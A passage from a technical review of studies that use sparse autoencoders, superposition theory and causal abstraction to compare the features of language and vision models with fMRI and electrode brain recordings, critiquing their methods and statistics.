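| Regression, SAE features in one copy to units in the other | Generally rose |
| Regression, SAE features in both copies | Fell |

Longon and colleagues suggest that ResNet50's intermediate layer has simpler features that are already fairly separate, so the SAE's errors outweigh the benefit of separating them further. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Independently measuring how sparse the features are at each depth would test it.

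The drop when both copies were decomposed is harder to reconcile with the theory. If the SAEs had recovered the same features from both networks, each feature would have an exact counterpart and regression should do very well. In the small networks, too, decomposing both beat using the raw units only at the largest size. Longon and colleagues attribute the drop to the combined errors of two imperfect SAEs and to redundant features in the enlarged lists. If so, the SAEs were still far from recovering a common set of features.

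The test of brain prediction used fMRI recordings from four people who had each seen 10,000 photographs three times. Ridge regression predicted voxel responses in the higher ventral visual cortex from the activations in a late layer of each network. For the subject shown in the main results, replacing those activations with SAE features raised the noise-corrected score by 13.9 per cent for ResNet50 and 3.5 per cent for the vision transformer. The other three people showed a similar pattern. Only the network activations were decomposed, because there was too little data to train a reliable SAE on the voxels.

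In *Disentangling Superpositions*, Zeng and Gallant (2025) predicted fMRI responses to stories from sparse features that each stood for an interpretable concept. Their model predicted the responses as well as conventional dense models, but no better. The sparse model's weights showed directly which concepts each voxel responded to, which helped separate overlapping maps of time, space and number. Errors in the sparse features may have cancelled out a real gain in prediction, but the result gives no sign that superposition had been lowering scores for language.

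### Whether the SAE recovers features or builds new ones

A higher score after decomposition doesn't prove that the SAE has undone superposition. The SAE's encoder is non-linear, so besides adding predictors, it gives the regression combinations of the original activations that a linear model couldn't have formed. Some of these combinations could predict a voxel well even if the network never used them as features. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE may be constructing new representations.

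The control for the length and sparsity of the list was an SAE with the same architecture but random, untrained weights. The soft-matching tests compared the random SAE's features from one network with a trained SAE's features from the other. Features from random weights are unlikely to match trained ones, so this control is easy to beat. The regression version is fairer because the random features had to predict the other network's units directly. But neither version can distinguish features that the network already had from useful ones that the SAE created during training.

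A more demanding control would train most of the SAE while holding its feature directions close to random ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this with language models. These SAEs explained as much of the activations' variance as a fully trained SAE of the standard type, and only 6 per cent less than trained SAEs of their own type. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. Nobody has reported running the visual cortex test with this control. If the 13.9 per cent gain still appeared with near-random directions, it wouldn't depend on the SAE finding the right ones.

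Liu and colleagues also compared layers of pretrained image models from two families, DINO and CLIP. In most pairs, one model's SAE features predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. But the researchers trained the SAEs for each pair jointly, partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's features. The features had therefore been trained to make the prediction on which they were tested, while the raw activations were mapped only by linear regression. The theory predicts these higher scores, but a flexible non-linear mapping might have produced them without any superposition.

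### Correlated features and similar arrangements

The theory assumes that features vary independently, and the predicted score depends heavily on this. If the 1,000 features were correlated so that all their variation lay along ten independent directions of equal variance, the calculation for random matrices would use 10 in place of 1,000, and the expected similarity would be 100/111, or 0.90. Real features fall between these extremes, so 0.09 illustrates the effect but doesn't estimate it for any actual model and brain. A high score may also reflect a few broad patterns that the systems share, and provide little evidence about the detailed features.

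Correlations also influence how a network arranges its features. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Under strong compression, or with a training penalty on large weights, words with related meanings clustered together, and the months of the year formed a circle. "December" lay near "Christmas", so the presence of one helped the network to reconstruct the other. This overlap between features was useful, whereas the usual account of superposition treats overlap as noise to be minimised.

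If two systems learn from data with the same correlations, they may arrange their features in similar ways. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this in vision transformers that classified images through a narrow layer. For each training run, they calculated the cosine between every pair of class directions. These cosines form the Gram matrix of the directions scaled to length one. Across runs with different random starting values, the matrices correlated at 0.80 to 0.99, compared with about zero expected for independent random matrices.

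These networks had the same design and were trained on the same images, and the features were the classes they had to identify. A brain and a language model have much less in common, but the result still undermines the assumption that separately trained systems arrange their features independently. Liu and colleagues mention a similar difficulty in biology, where some cells, such as those that respond to faces, have much the same tuning across individuals and species. Superposition explains less of a low similarity score the more alike the two systems' arrangements are.

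### Whether brains use superposition

It is also unsettled whether brains use superposition. According to *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, codes in which neurons respond to a mixture of properties are ubiquitous in the prefrontal cortex. But superposition requires a particular kind of mixing, in which each unit's response is a weighted sum of features and there are more features than units. Much of the mixing in higher areas of the cortex is non-linear. For example, a neuron might respond to a red light only when it appears on the left, rather than adding a response to "red" to a response to "left". The review *Neural population coding* reports that non-linear mixing increases the number of dimensions that the population's activity occupies and makes information easier to read out with a weighted sum. Superposition instead squeezes features into fewer dimensions,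 which makes them harder to read out that way.

The direct evidence for superposition in the brain is tentative. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues looked for interpretable directions in artificial and biological recordings and concluded that superposition "may underlie" representations in the brain. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, describe the evidence for superposition in neural networks as ample. David Klindt also co-wrote the papers by Liu and colleagues and by Longon and colleagues, so the case for correcting brain comparisons for superposition comes largely from one group of collaborators.

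Each fMRI voxel pools many neurons, so it would mix features even if every neuron carried only one. A low score could then hide shared features whatever code the neurons use. But the recovery theorem would not necessarily help, since it requires a mixture that keeps different sparse patterns distinguishable. If the neurons for two features were always intermingled in the same proportions, every voxel would respond to both features in the same ratio, and no SAE could separate them from the voxel data alone.

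## Identifying the features that models and brains share

A similarity score is a single number, so even a well-corrected one can't identify a property that a model and a brain both represent. The weights of a regression on raw activations can't either. Zeng and Gallant point out that when features share units, different combinations of features can produce identical predictions, so the weights don't show which combination a voxel responds to. In *A Case for Sparse Positive Alignment of Neural Systems*, Prince (2024) found a related problem in a case study of visual selectivity for faces and scenes. Ordinary encoding scores didn't distinguish models with brain-like feature tuning from models without it. Prince recommends sparse, positive weights, which stop a regression from building a response to faces by subtracting some units from others.

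Several groups have replaced the raw activations with SAE features, so that they can see which features predict each voxel.

### From one voxel to a short list of features

Lepori and colleagues passed Gemma-2-2B's layer 12 activations through an SAE's encoder for each of the 200 sentences that eight people had heard in the 7-tesla scanner, then averaged each feature's strength over the sentence's tokens. They also calculated each sentence's average surprisal, a common measure of how hard a sentence is to process, and kept it as a separate predictor.

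With up to 32,000 features and only 200 sentences, a regression could fit almost any voxel's responses, noise included. They therefore kept the 8,000 features most closely related to the voxel and chose among those with LASSO regression, which penalises the absolute size of the weights:

$$\hat{w}_v = \arg\min_w \frac{1}{2n}\lVert y_v - Zw\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert w\rVert_1$$

Here $Z$ holds the feature strengths and $n$ is the number of sentences. Unlike ridge regression, LASSO sets many weights to exactly zero. If the voxel's responses and the features are standardised, the features are uncorrelated, and feature $j$ correlates with the voxel at $r_j$, its weight is

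$$\hat{w}_j = \mathrm{sign}(r_j)\max(|r_j|-\alpha,\,0)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, LASSO drops a feature that correlates at 0.08 and keeps one that correlates at 0.30 but shrinks its weight by a third, to 0.20. Lepori and colleagues therefore refitted each voxel with ridge regression, using only the selected features and surprisal. For the prediction scores, they repeated the selection and refitting within each of five training sets, so the test sentences did not influence which features were selected.

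To interpret a voxel, they fitted the regression to all 200 sentences, noted the sign of each selected feature, and read the passages that most activate that feature. A positive sign means the voxel responds more strongly when the feature is present. They then tested whether the same features predicted other voxels with the same signs, both in the same person and in other people.

The features selected for a single voxel could easily depend on which sentences were used. When two features are nearly identical, LASSO tends to keep one and drop the other, and changing a few sentences can reverse the choice. Lepori and colleagues tested this by analysing two halves of the sentences separately. Of the 15 features selected most often across voxels in each half, 11 were the same. The lists for single voxels agreed much less, and on average only 19 to 24 per cent of the features on either half's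 list were on both. The method is therefore more reliable for describing groups of voxels than individual ones.

### Surprisal and content in the language network

An earlier analysis of the same recordings had found two main patterns in how voxels responded to the sentences, one related to how hard a sentence was to process and the other to how abstract its meaning was. For each end of each pattern, Lepori and colleagues picked the 20 left-hemisphere voxels per person that fitted it best, giving four groups of 160. In the voxels that responded most to difficult sentences, surprisal alone predicted responses as well as surprisal combined with any of the model's features. In the "abstract" and "concrete" voxels, adding the model's features improved the predictions significantly.

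The study compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE). A Matryoshka SAE learns its features in five nested sets. The first 128 features must roughly reconstruct the model's activations on their own, and each further set corrects what the earlier ones missed, so early features tend to be general and later ones narrow. With an average of 18 selected features per voxel, this SAE predicted brain responses about as well as the raw activations did. A more standard SAE did somewhat worse. Both did better than features taken from mismatched sentences.

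A feature for scenery and locations had a negative weight in 156 of the 160 abstract voxels, and one for emotions and relationships had a positive weight in 144. These weights agree with the earlier interpretation of the voxels. Their consistency across people is partly expected, because the researchers chose all 160 voxels for following the same pattern over the same 200 sentences, so features that predict one voxel should predict most of the rest. More informatively, a feature for people involved in events lowered the response of abstract voxels but didn't reliably predict the response of concrete ones, so the two groups don't simply respond in opposite ways.

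The analysis of the language network avoids this problem because it used voxels identified in a separate task, which compared sentences with strings of non-words. Feature lists transferred well between the network's five regions. A list from one voxel predicted other voxels about as well in a different region (average normalised score 0.50) as in the same region (0.51). The average was 0.61 within a person and 0.49 between people. The features added clearly to surprisal in temporal regions, but added nothing significant in the middle frontal gyrus.

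The same contrast appeared in two other datasets with different people and material, both recorded at the more usual 3 tesla. In one, five people read 1,000 sentences. The other had group-averaged responses to nine stories of about five minutes each. In all three datasets, the middle frontal gyrus gained least from the features and the anterior temporal region gained most, which makes this the best-supported result in the study.

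A feature can help predict brain activity even if the brain doesn't represent that feature. One of the two features most often selected for the language network responds only to the first token of a text, so its average over a sentence falls as the number of tokens rises. For example, a value of 12 at the first token gives an average of 1.2 over ten tokens and 0.8 over 15. All the sentences had the same number of words, so those with more tokens contained rare words that the model's vocabulary had split into pieces. The average therefore tracks rare words, which are harder for people to process, but only as a side effect of tokenisation and averaging.

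### Whether general features do most of the work

Across the language network, the regressions selected 828 features at least once but relied heavily on the first 128. Those 128 make up 0.4 per cent of the Matryoshka features, yet they predicted responses better than the other 30,000 or so combined. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the brain's responses follow the broad dimensions of the model's representations rather than their many fine distinctions.

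Part of this advantage could be statistical. On these sentences, 122 of the first 128 features were active at least once, compared with 10,846 of the others. If all these features varied independently and were unrelated to a voxel, the best of 122 would typically correlate with it at about 0.22 by chance over 160 training sentences, and the best of 10,846 at about 0.31. A regression choosing from the longer list will therefore pick more features that match the voxel only by chance and don't help predict the test sentences. The lists are less unequal when the five sets are compared one at a time, and the most general set still predicted best. The early sets were also more predictive for the stories.

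Narrow features are also rarely active. A feature for cooks might be active in two of 200 sentences, too few to learn much about it from a regression. Lepori and colleagues found that each set had between 37 and 51 features that were active in at least 50 sentences, so the later sets did not lack common features. But a feature that is active in a quarter of all sentences is probably not a good example of a fine distinction. Testing fine distinctions would take many more sentences.

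### A group of voxels that respond to people

Lepori and colleagues also examined voxels that responded reliably to the sentences but followed neither of the two main patterns. The model's features predicted most of these poorly, with an average normalised score of about 0.1. But 32 of the 160 voxels formed a cluster in which the features selected for one voxel also predicted the others. Ten features described the cluster, including features for relationships and emotions, people taking action, and pronouns.

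The researchers then fixed these ten features and searched 1,490 more voxels of the same type, without using any information about location. The features predicted 275 of them well. The researchers counted one of these voxels as matching the "people" profile if at least seven of its ten weights had the same sign as in the original cluster. Five of the eight participants had more than three matching voxels. In those five, 143 of the 178 matching voxels (80 per cent) lay in a part of the left temporoparietal junction associated with theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think. Only 20 of the 86 well-predicted voxels that did not match the profile (23 per cent) lay there.

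If each sign were a coin toss, about 17 per cent of voxels would match on seven or more of the ten features. In these participants, 67 per cent of the well-predicted voxels did. Chance is unlikely to explain this, although neighbouring voxels share signal and noise, so 178 voxels amount to far fewer than 178 independent observations. The voxels' function is less certain, because the region's boundary came from an atlas based on other people and the eight participants never did a theory-of-mind task in the scanner. The voxels could respond to any mention of a person without taking part in reasoning about minds. The profile also needs testing on new sentences, because the researchers used all 200 sentences to choose the ten features.

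### Which kinds of meaning predict which regions

In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) sorted model features by type before relating them to the brain. They used public brain recordings of eight people who listened to 27 stories, about six hours per person, and held out whole stories for testing. They trained SAEs on every fourth layer of GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4 then labelled each feature as semantic, syntactic, lexical (responding to the form of a word), related to prediction, or other, based on the 20 tokens that most activated it and a few words of context.

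At the best layer of GPT-2 XL, about 6,700 semantic features recovered 94 per cent of the full set's correlation with brain responses.

| Predictors from layer 24 | Correlation | Share of the full score |
|---|---|---|
| All SAE features | 0.304 | 100% |
| Semantic features | 0.285 | 94% |
| Random features with the same total variance | 0.213 | 70% |
| Random features, same number | 0.198 | 65% |
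| All features except semantic ones | 0.189 | 62% |

Semantic features alone reach 94 per cent, but the other features reach 62 per cent without them, so much of the information is available from either group. Guo and colleagues estimate that semantic features uniquely account for 52 per cent of the variance that the full model explains, and that another 28 per cent is shared between feature types. The evidence that meaning matters is the substantial gap between 0.285 and the random baselines.

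The brain regressions had no control features for position or word rate, and the paper describes the timing step inconsistently. The main text describes averaging the words' features within each scan, while an appendix describes integrating them. Integrating would let the features carry information about word rate, which, along with position, accounted for much of the match in other datasets.

#### Checking the labels

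Two graduate students checked GPT-4's labels on 500 features, 100 from each category. Guo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They put overall disagreement at 14 per cent and say that the students relabelled 11 per cent of the "semantic" features, but in their own table these figures are 21 per cent and 18 per cent. Moving the reported 11 per cent out of the semantic group lowered the group's correlation only from 0.285 to 0.274, so labelling errors of about this size wouldn't overturn the main result.

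Claude 3 Opus relabelled 200 of the features, and its labels largely matched GPT-4's (kappa = 0.84). This suggests the labels are reproducible, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that two language models' labels could match because both make the same mistakes.

#### The map of meanings

Guo and colleagues also divided the semantic features into five kinds: concrete things, events, emotions, social and mental life, and places. They compared how well each kind predicted each of five brain regions, which gives 25 combinations. Before looking at the SAE results, they used three earlier lines of research to choose the ten combinations they expected to be strongest. For example, they expected emotion features to predict the anterior temporal and dorsomedial prefrontal regions well. The rank correlation between the expected and observed patterns was 0.72. The highest possible value was about 0.85,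 because each combination was only marked as expected to be among the strongest or not. Seven combinations were statistically significant after correction, and six of those were among the ten chosen in advance.

Some of the agreement may arise because semantic features predict responses better in some regions than in others, whatever the kind of meaning. Three of the ten predicted combinations involve the posterior temporal region, where semantic features predicted responses best overall, and only one involves the dorsomedial prefrontal region, where they did worst. Ranking the kinds of meaning within each region would remove this effect. However, a separate test found that the kind of meaning that best predicted responses varied significantly between regions, so the map probably doesn't just reflect differences in overall predictability.

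The predictions are also less independent than the paper suggests. Alexander Huth and Jack Gallant co-wrote two of the three sources, and Huth co-wrote the paper that released the recordings. The stated rule required two sources for each predicted combination, but the prediction linking events to the inferior frontal region has only one. The text also reports seven significant combinations but lists eight.

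Simpler descriptions of the words did worse than SAE features. Ratings of how concrete, pleasant, arousing and social each word is reached a correlation of 0.194 with brain responses and 0.31 with the predicted map. SAE features may have done better because they can respond to a word's meaning in context, which a fixed rating can't, but there were also thousands of them and only four ratings.

#### Patching the predictor

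Guo and colleagues describe another of their tests as activation patching. They replaced the semantic features with their average values and measured how much worse the encoding model predicted brain activity. Unlike ordinary patching, this changed only the regression's inputs and not the language model's computation, so it does not show that the language model relies on these features. It also does not show what causes activity in the brain, because the brain recordings stayed the same.

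The reported drop of 0.14 in squared correlation can't be right as stated, because the full model's squared correlation is only 0.092 (a correlation of 0.304). Refitting the regression without the semantic features gives a clearer answer, a correlation of 0.194, but this is close to the 0.189 in the table and adds little to it.

They also report that semantic features improve predictions of word reading times beyond what word length, frequency and surprisal provide, but the statistics are doubtful. They reduced the features to 50 components. If all 50 entered the model as predictors, the test statistic of 76.8 for self-paced reading gives a p-value of about 0.009, not the reported value below 0.001. By the same calculation, neither eye-tracking result would be significant.

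### Where the two studies differ

The studies by Lepori and by Guo measured different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about surprisal. Lepori and colleagues found that surprisal is enough to explain some voxels and one whole region, while Guo and colleagues found that features related to prediction uniquely account for only 7 per cent of the explained variance.

| | Lepori and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
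|---|---|---|
| Material | 200 separate sentences | 27 stories |
| Features per voxel | About 18, selected | Thousands, all with some weight |
| Surprisal | In every regression | Not in the brain regressions |
| How features are grouped | From general to narrow | By type of content |

Guo and colleagues counted a feature as related to prediction if it followed the model's uncertainty about the next word, whereas surprisal depends on which word then arrives. A model can be very uncertain and still give the actual word a fairly high probability, or it can give a high probability to the wrong word. If the regression leaves out surprisal, its effect could be attributed to semantic features that happen to be active on unexpected words. Guo and colleagues found that semantic features explained a smaller share of the score in the inferior frontal region than in the temporal ones, which fits with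 the weaker role of content that Lepori and colleagues found in frontal areas. Adding surprisal to the regressions on the stories would show how much of the semantic advantage remains.

The studies also seem to conflict over fine-grained features mostly because they tested different things. Guo and colleagues present the detail of their 16,000 to 32,000 features as an advance, but their main results pool those features into five types or five kinds of meaning. They never compared general features with narrow ones. One of their comparisons suggests that the detail adds little to prediction. An earlier method that describes text through about 100 yes-or-no questions reached a correlation of 0.278, not significantly below the 0.285 for semantic features. But Lepori and colleagues found that their features did better than a 29-question version of the same method. Neither study gives good evidence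 that brain responses depend on fine distinctions between a model's features.

### Features before and after a word

fMRI is too slow to show whether different features matter at different moments. Kleinman and Goldstein, in *Back to the Feature* (2026), used electrodes on the surface of the brain to record people listening to a spoken story. When they examined the model's raw dimensions, the same ones seemed to matter everywhere and at all times. They attribute this to units that each take part in many features. After decomposing the activations with an SAE and selecting features with LASSO, they found different subsets for the superior temporal gyrus and the inferior frontal gyrus, and different subsets before and after a word began.

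The difference in timing is hard to interpret. The Sherlock Holmes recordings showed that the vector for an upcoming word can predict earlier brain activity simply because neighbouring words carry information about each other. So the features selected before a word begins might be those that carry the most information about the previous word. Running the same selection on the sound of the story instead of the brain recordings would test this. If it selected the same early features, they would not be evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words.

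The difference between regions seems to conflict with the shared set of features that Lepori and colleagues found across the language network. Both findings could be right, because regions that respond to much the same properties over a whole sentence might respond to them in a different order within it. But differences in the features LASSO selects are also weak evidence that the regions respond to different features, since LASSO selected quite different features for the same voxel from two halves of the same data. A stronger test is whether features selected for one region predict that region better than they predict the other, and in the fMRI data there was hardly any difference.

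### Decomposing the recordings themselves

All these studies start with the model's features and look for them in the brain, so they can't find brain features that the model lacks. Other researchers decompose the brain recordings directly.

Ba describes a method for single neurons called DUNL, short for Deconvolutional Unrolled Neural Learning. It treats a neuron's activity as a sum of standard responses, each triggered by an event:

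$$\lambda(t) = g\left(b + \sum_k (h_k * x_k)(t)\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the firing rate, $b$ is the neuron's baseline and $g$ converts the total to a rate. The kernel $h_k$ is the shape of one kind of response. The code $x_k$ gives the strength of that response at each moment it begins and is zero at all other times. The symbol $*$ means that a scaled copy of the kernel starts at each of those moments. If the kernel is (1, 3, 1) and events occur at time 1 with strength 2 and at time 3 with strength 1, the sum is (2, 6, 3, 3, 1). The two responses overlap at time 3, and the method has to recover the separate events from the total.

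Ba's collaborators used DUNL to separate two components in the activity of dopamine neurons, one for how noticeable a stimulus was and one for how valuable it was. DUNL separates responses that overlap in time within a single neuron, whereas the SAEs used on language models separate features mixed across many units at one moment.

The method discovers less when researchers specify more in advance. In *Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice*, the researchers supplied the timing of every odour pulse and allowed one kernel per neuron in the olfactory cortex. The method could therefore learn the shape and strength of each neuron's response, but not which events the neuron responded to. Ba also notes that people usually have to label the components, and asks whether those components are the ground truth.

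*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) puts an SAE inside a transformer trained on recordings from 256 mice. This approach is less direct because the features it finds belong to a model of the neural data. Researchers would still have to show that the neurons themselves have these features.

#### Voxel patterns in visual cortex

Vision researchers have decomposed voxel responses for more than a decade. In 2022, for example, Meenakshi Khosla, N. Apurva Ratan Murty and Nancy Kanwisher reported a component of visual cortex that responded selectively to food. They found it without first deciding what to look for.

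In *BrainExplore*, Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of search. They used fMRI recordings of eight people who had each seen about 10,000 photographs, and decomposed the responses in each visual region into patterns of voxels. For each pattern, they collected the photographs that activated it most and checked how many shared a concept from a list of about 1,300, such as "open mouth". AI models wrote the list and labelled each photograph with the concepts that applied.

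They compared SAEs with single voxels and with three older methods: principal component analysis (PCA), non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and independent component analysis (ICA). To get more data, they also used a model to predict brain responses to 120,000 further photographs. The table gives the average number of concepts per person that matched at least one pattern with a score above 0.5.

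| Method | Measured responses only | With predicted responses added |
|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 |
| PCA | 20 | 78 |
| NMF | 19 | 61 |
| ICA | 11 | 207 |
| SAE | 104 | 219 |

SAEs did best in both conditions. Some of that lead may come from SAEs producing many more patterns, each of which is another chance to match a concept. ICA came close with the predicted responses. The patterns included ones for surfing and toothbrushing in a region known for responding to bodies, and separate ones for commercial buildings and stone architecture in a region known for responding to scenes.

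Another problem is that the predicted responses come from an artificial model, so a pattern that is clear in them may reflect how that model groups photographs. Wasserman and colleagues also tested every pattern on measured responses, but the final score averages the measured and predicted results, so a strong match in the predicted data can make up for a weak one in the measured data. The measured result also depends on few photographs, because the score uses only the top 0.2 per cent, or about 20 of the 10,000 that each person saw.

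The concepts were partly consistent across people. In the body region, 84 per cent were consistent between pairs of people and 61 per cent across all eight, both significantly above chance. In three of the nine regions tested, however, the overlap never differed significantly from chance, although it was 67 to 73 per cent between pairs.

#### Learning from both sides at once

*Crosscoders Identify Shared or Specific Features* combines the two approaches in a study of people listening to natural language. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for two systems, here fMRI responses and a language model's activations. The paper classifies each feature as shared, brain-specific or model-specific by how much it helps predict each of the two. Features for language about the body, family and action tended to be brain-specific, while those for colloquial expressions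 tended to be model-specific.

A brain-specific label is more informative than a model-specific one. A feature might look specific to the model only because fMRI is too noisy or too coarse to detect it in the brain. Noise is a poor explanation for a feature that looks specific to the brain, because researchers can read the model's activations exactly. If the model really lacks something that brains represent when people hear about bodies and families, this method could find it, whereas a search that starts from the model's features could not. The model might still represent the same content in a form that the crosscoder's decoder can't express.

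### Limits that matter for prediction and for shared features

A set of SAE features can predict well even if retraining the SAE would produce a different set. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a close counterpart in the other SAE, with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42 per cent of features were shared for a small model, Pythia 160M, and 30 per cent for a much larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. Even across nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in one appeared in none of the others. Training for longer increased the overlap, and SAEs with more features overlapped less.

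However, the features that recur contribute most to an SAE's reconstruction. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, by a looser criterion that considered only decoder directions. Removing features that recurred in nearly every run badly damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions. Removing four times as many features that almost never recurred had little effect. The unstable features were also active less often, and their descriptions more often concerned fragments of words than meanings.

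Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features together covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. Similarly, a position on a map can be given by how far north and east it is, or by how far north-east and south-east, because both pairs of axes cover the same plane. A regression can therefore predict a voxel using the features from any run, even though the individual features differ. This may be why results for whole groups of features vary so little between runs. When Guo and colleagues trained SAEs from three starting points, their measures varied by less than 0.003.

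A claim that the brain shares one particular feature depends on that feature appearing consistently across SAEs, but Lepori and colleagues used only one ready-made SAE of each type. Their general features are probably among the more stable ones because they are active so often. Still, confirming that the "people" profile recurs would require several Matryoshka SAEs.

Splitting and absorption cause a similar problem. As Paulo and Belrose note, a broad feature in a small SAE can become several narrow ones in a larger SAE. A narrow feature can also absorb part of a broad one, as in the earlier example of "short". A regression can add the pieces back together, so prediction accuracy drops little. But the number of features needed to predict a voxel then depends on the size of the SAE, as does whether the voxel appears to respond to "people" or to politicians and singers separately. Matryoshka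 SAEs reduce this problem by forcing the early features to stay general, but researchers still choose where one set of features ends and the next begins.

Readable labels are weak evidence that a feature is real. In a test with artificial data, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four leading types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, even though they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. On real language models, SAEs with partly random features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. If these partly random SAEs also produced short lists of sensibly labelled features that predicted voxel responses, the labels could not be used to identify what the model and the brain have in common.

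A feature's label also describes only the passages that activate it most. In the study by Lepori and colleagues, the top examples for the "people" feature include passages about a chef and a singer who ran for president, and the fuller description is "public figures involved in events". In the brain experiment, the regression used the feature's average strength over short sentences, most of which probably activated it weakly or not at all. To justify the label, researchers would have to show that it also fits these weaker activations.

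A common criticism of SAEs is that their features may have no causal role in the model. Lepori and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their method, which needs only an interpretable set of predictors. They are right about predicting and describing voxels, but not about the stronger claim that a model and a brain organise language by the same features. If removing the "people" feature made no difference to how the model handles sentences about people, the feature's match with brain activity would show at most that both track the same property of the text.

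Each fMRI voxel pools the activity of many neurons, which limits both how well features can predict brain responses and what we can conclude about the features that models and brains share. The success of general features in fMRI therefore doesn't show that the brain lacks narrow ones. Testing general and narrow features separately on electrode recordings, which pool far fewer neurons, would help determine whether general features do better because of how the brain represents information or because of fMRI's low resolution.

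## Testing whether brain and model use the same mechanism

A brain and a model can represent the same features but use them differently. Suppose two systems must choose "is" or "are" after the opening words of a sentence, and each represents both whether the subject is plural and whether the nearest noun is plural. One system chooses the verb based on the subject, and the other based on the nearest noun. After "The keys to the cabinets", both choose "are". Comparing their features would show a perfect match, and their choices would agree on most ordinary sentences.

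Researchers could tell the systems apart by testing them on "The keys to the cabinet", after which the first system still chooses "are" but the second chooses "is". They could also keep the original sentence and switch the subject feature inside each system from plural to singular, which would change only the first system's choice.

### Parts, interactions and matching effects

Two systems share a mechanism if they have corresponding parts, those parts influence one another in corresponding ways, and changing a part in one system has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the other. Finding a feature in both systems establishes only part of this, because a system may not use everything it represents. In human vision, for example, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise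 the object. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish information that is present from information that contributes to behaviour.

Changing part of a brain or model shows whether that part matters, but often not what it does. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on a brain region involved in zebra finch song. Temporarily silencing the region disrupts singing at once, but permanently destroying it causes only a passing deficit, because the sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits. In language models, removing a part can instead understate its role. When researchers remove an attention component, later components sometimes compensate, so the damage looks smaller than the component's normal contribution.

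Learning how parts depend on one another usually takes several interventions. During a delay before a movement, activity in both halves of a mouse's motor cortex predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the earlier pattern. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Hu and colleagues conclude that either half can maintain the movement plan and restore it in the other. A model with the same mechanism should recover when one half is silenced but not when both are.

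### Choosing the level of abstraction

No artificial network matches a brain down to its ion channels, so anyone who claims they share a mechanism has to specify which details must match. Cao and Yamins start from Kaplan and Craver's 2011 criterion. By this criterion, a model explains a phenomenon if its variables correspond to components of the mechanism and the mathematical dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between the components. Cao and Yamins add two conditions that limit how abstract the model may be.

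Their first condition is that the model must run: it has to produce the behaviour in question when given new inputs of the kind the brain receives. A diagram with one box for each visual area fails this condition because it can't be used to name the object in a photograph. How detailed the model must be depends on the behaviour to be explained. For example, predicting which images people misclassify takes more detail than matching their average accuracy.

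The second condition concerns how researchers map the model onto a brain. Even two monkeys don't have identical neurons, so comparing them already requires some transformation. If a weighted sum of neurons in monkey S can reproduce each neuron in monkey T, then

$$n_i^T(x) = \sum_j a_{ij}\, n_j^S(x)$$

for every image $x$, where the weights $a_{ij}$ stay the same from image to image. Cao and Yamins argue that researchers should map a model's units onto a monkey's neurons with this same class of transformation and nothing more flexible. The condition rules out some models that perform the task perfectly. In theory, a network with one enormous layer can approximate anything that a deep network computes. But turning that layer into the successive areas of the visual system would take a different kind of mapping from the one that relates two monkeys.

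It isn't yet known which class of transformation is right. When Cao and Yamins wrote, no experiment had recorded enough neurons under the same conditions to settle the question, and they treat weighted sums as a provisional choice. They suspect that this standard is too loose for several visual areas and too strict for none. Some patches of the inferior temporal cortex, for example, contain many face-selective neurons, and a weighted sum can change the proportion of such neurons. Even a good linear fit in each area doesn't test the causal half of Kaplan and Craver's criterion, because it compares activity without disturbing anything.

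### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the causal test. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations. The usual test is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the replacement activations come from a second input and the algorithm predicts the exact output.

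A network that adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, could first compute $S = a + b$ and then add $c$, or first compute $T = b + c$ and then add $a$. Both algorithms always give the right answer, so the network's outputs on ordinary inputs can't show which one it uses. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 4), whose sum is 7, and the source input is (5, 3, 1), whose sum is 9.

| Algorithm | Intermediate value from the source | Kept from the base | Predicted output |
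|---|---|---|---|
| $S = a + b$, then add $c$ | $S = 8$ | $c = 4$ | 12 |
| $T = b + c$, then add $a$ | $T = 4$ | $a = 1$ | 5 |

Suppose the network has two hidden units, $h_1 = a + b + c$ and $h_2 = a + b - c$, and outputs $h_1$. The hidden activity is (7, −1) for the base and (9, 7) for the source. The average of the two units equals $S$ and half their difference equals $c$, so neither unit holds $S$ by itself. To import $S$ from the source, a researcher raises the average from 3 to 8 and leaves half the difference at 4, which gives (12, 4). The network then outputs 12, as the first algorithm predicts.

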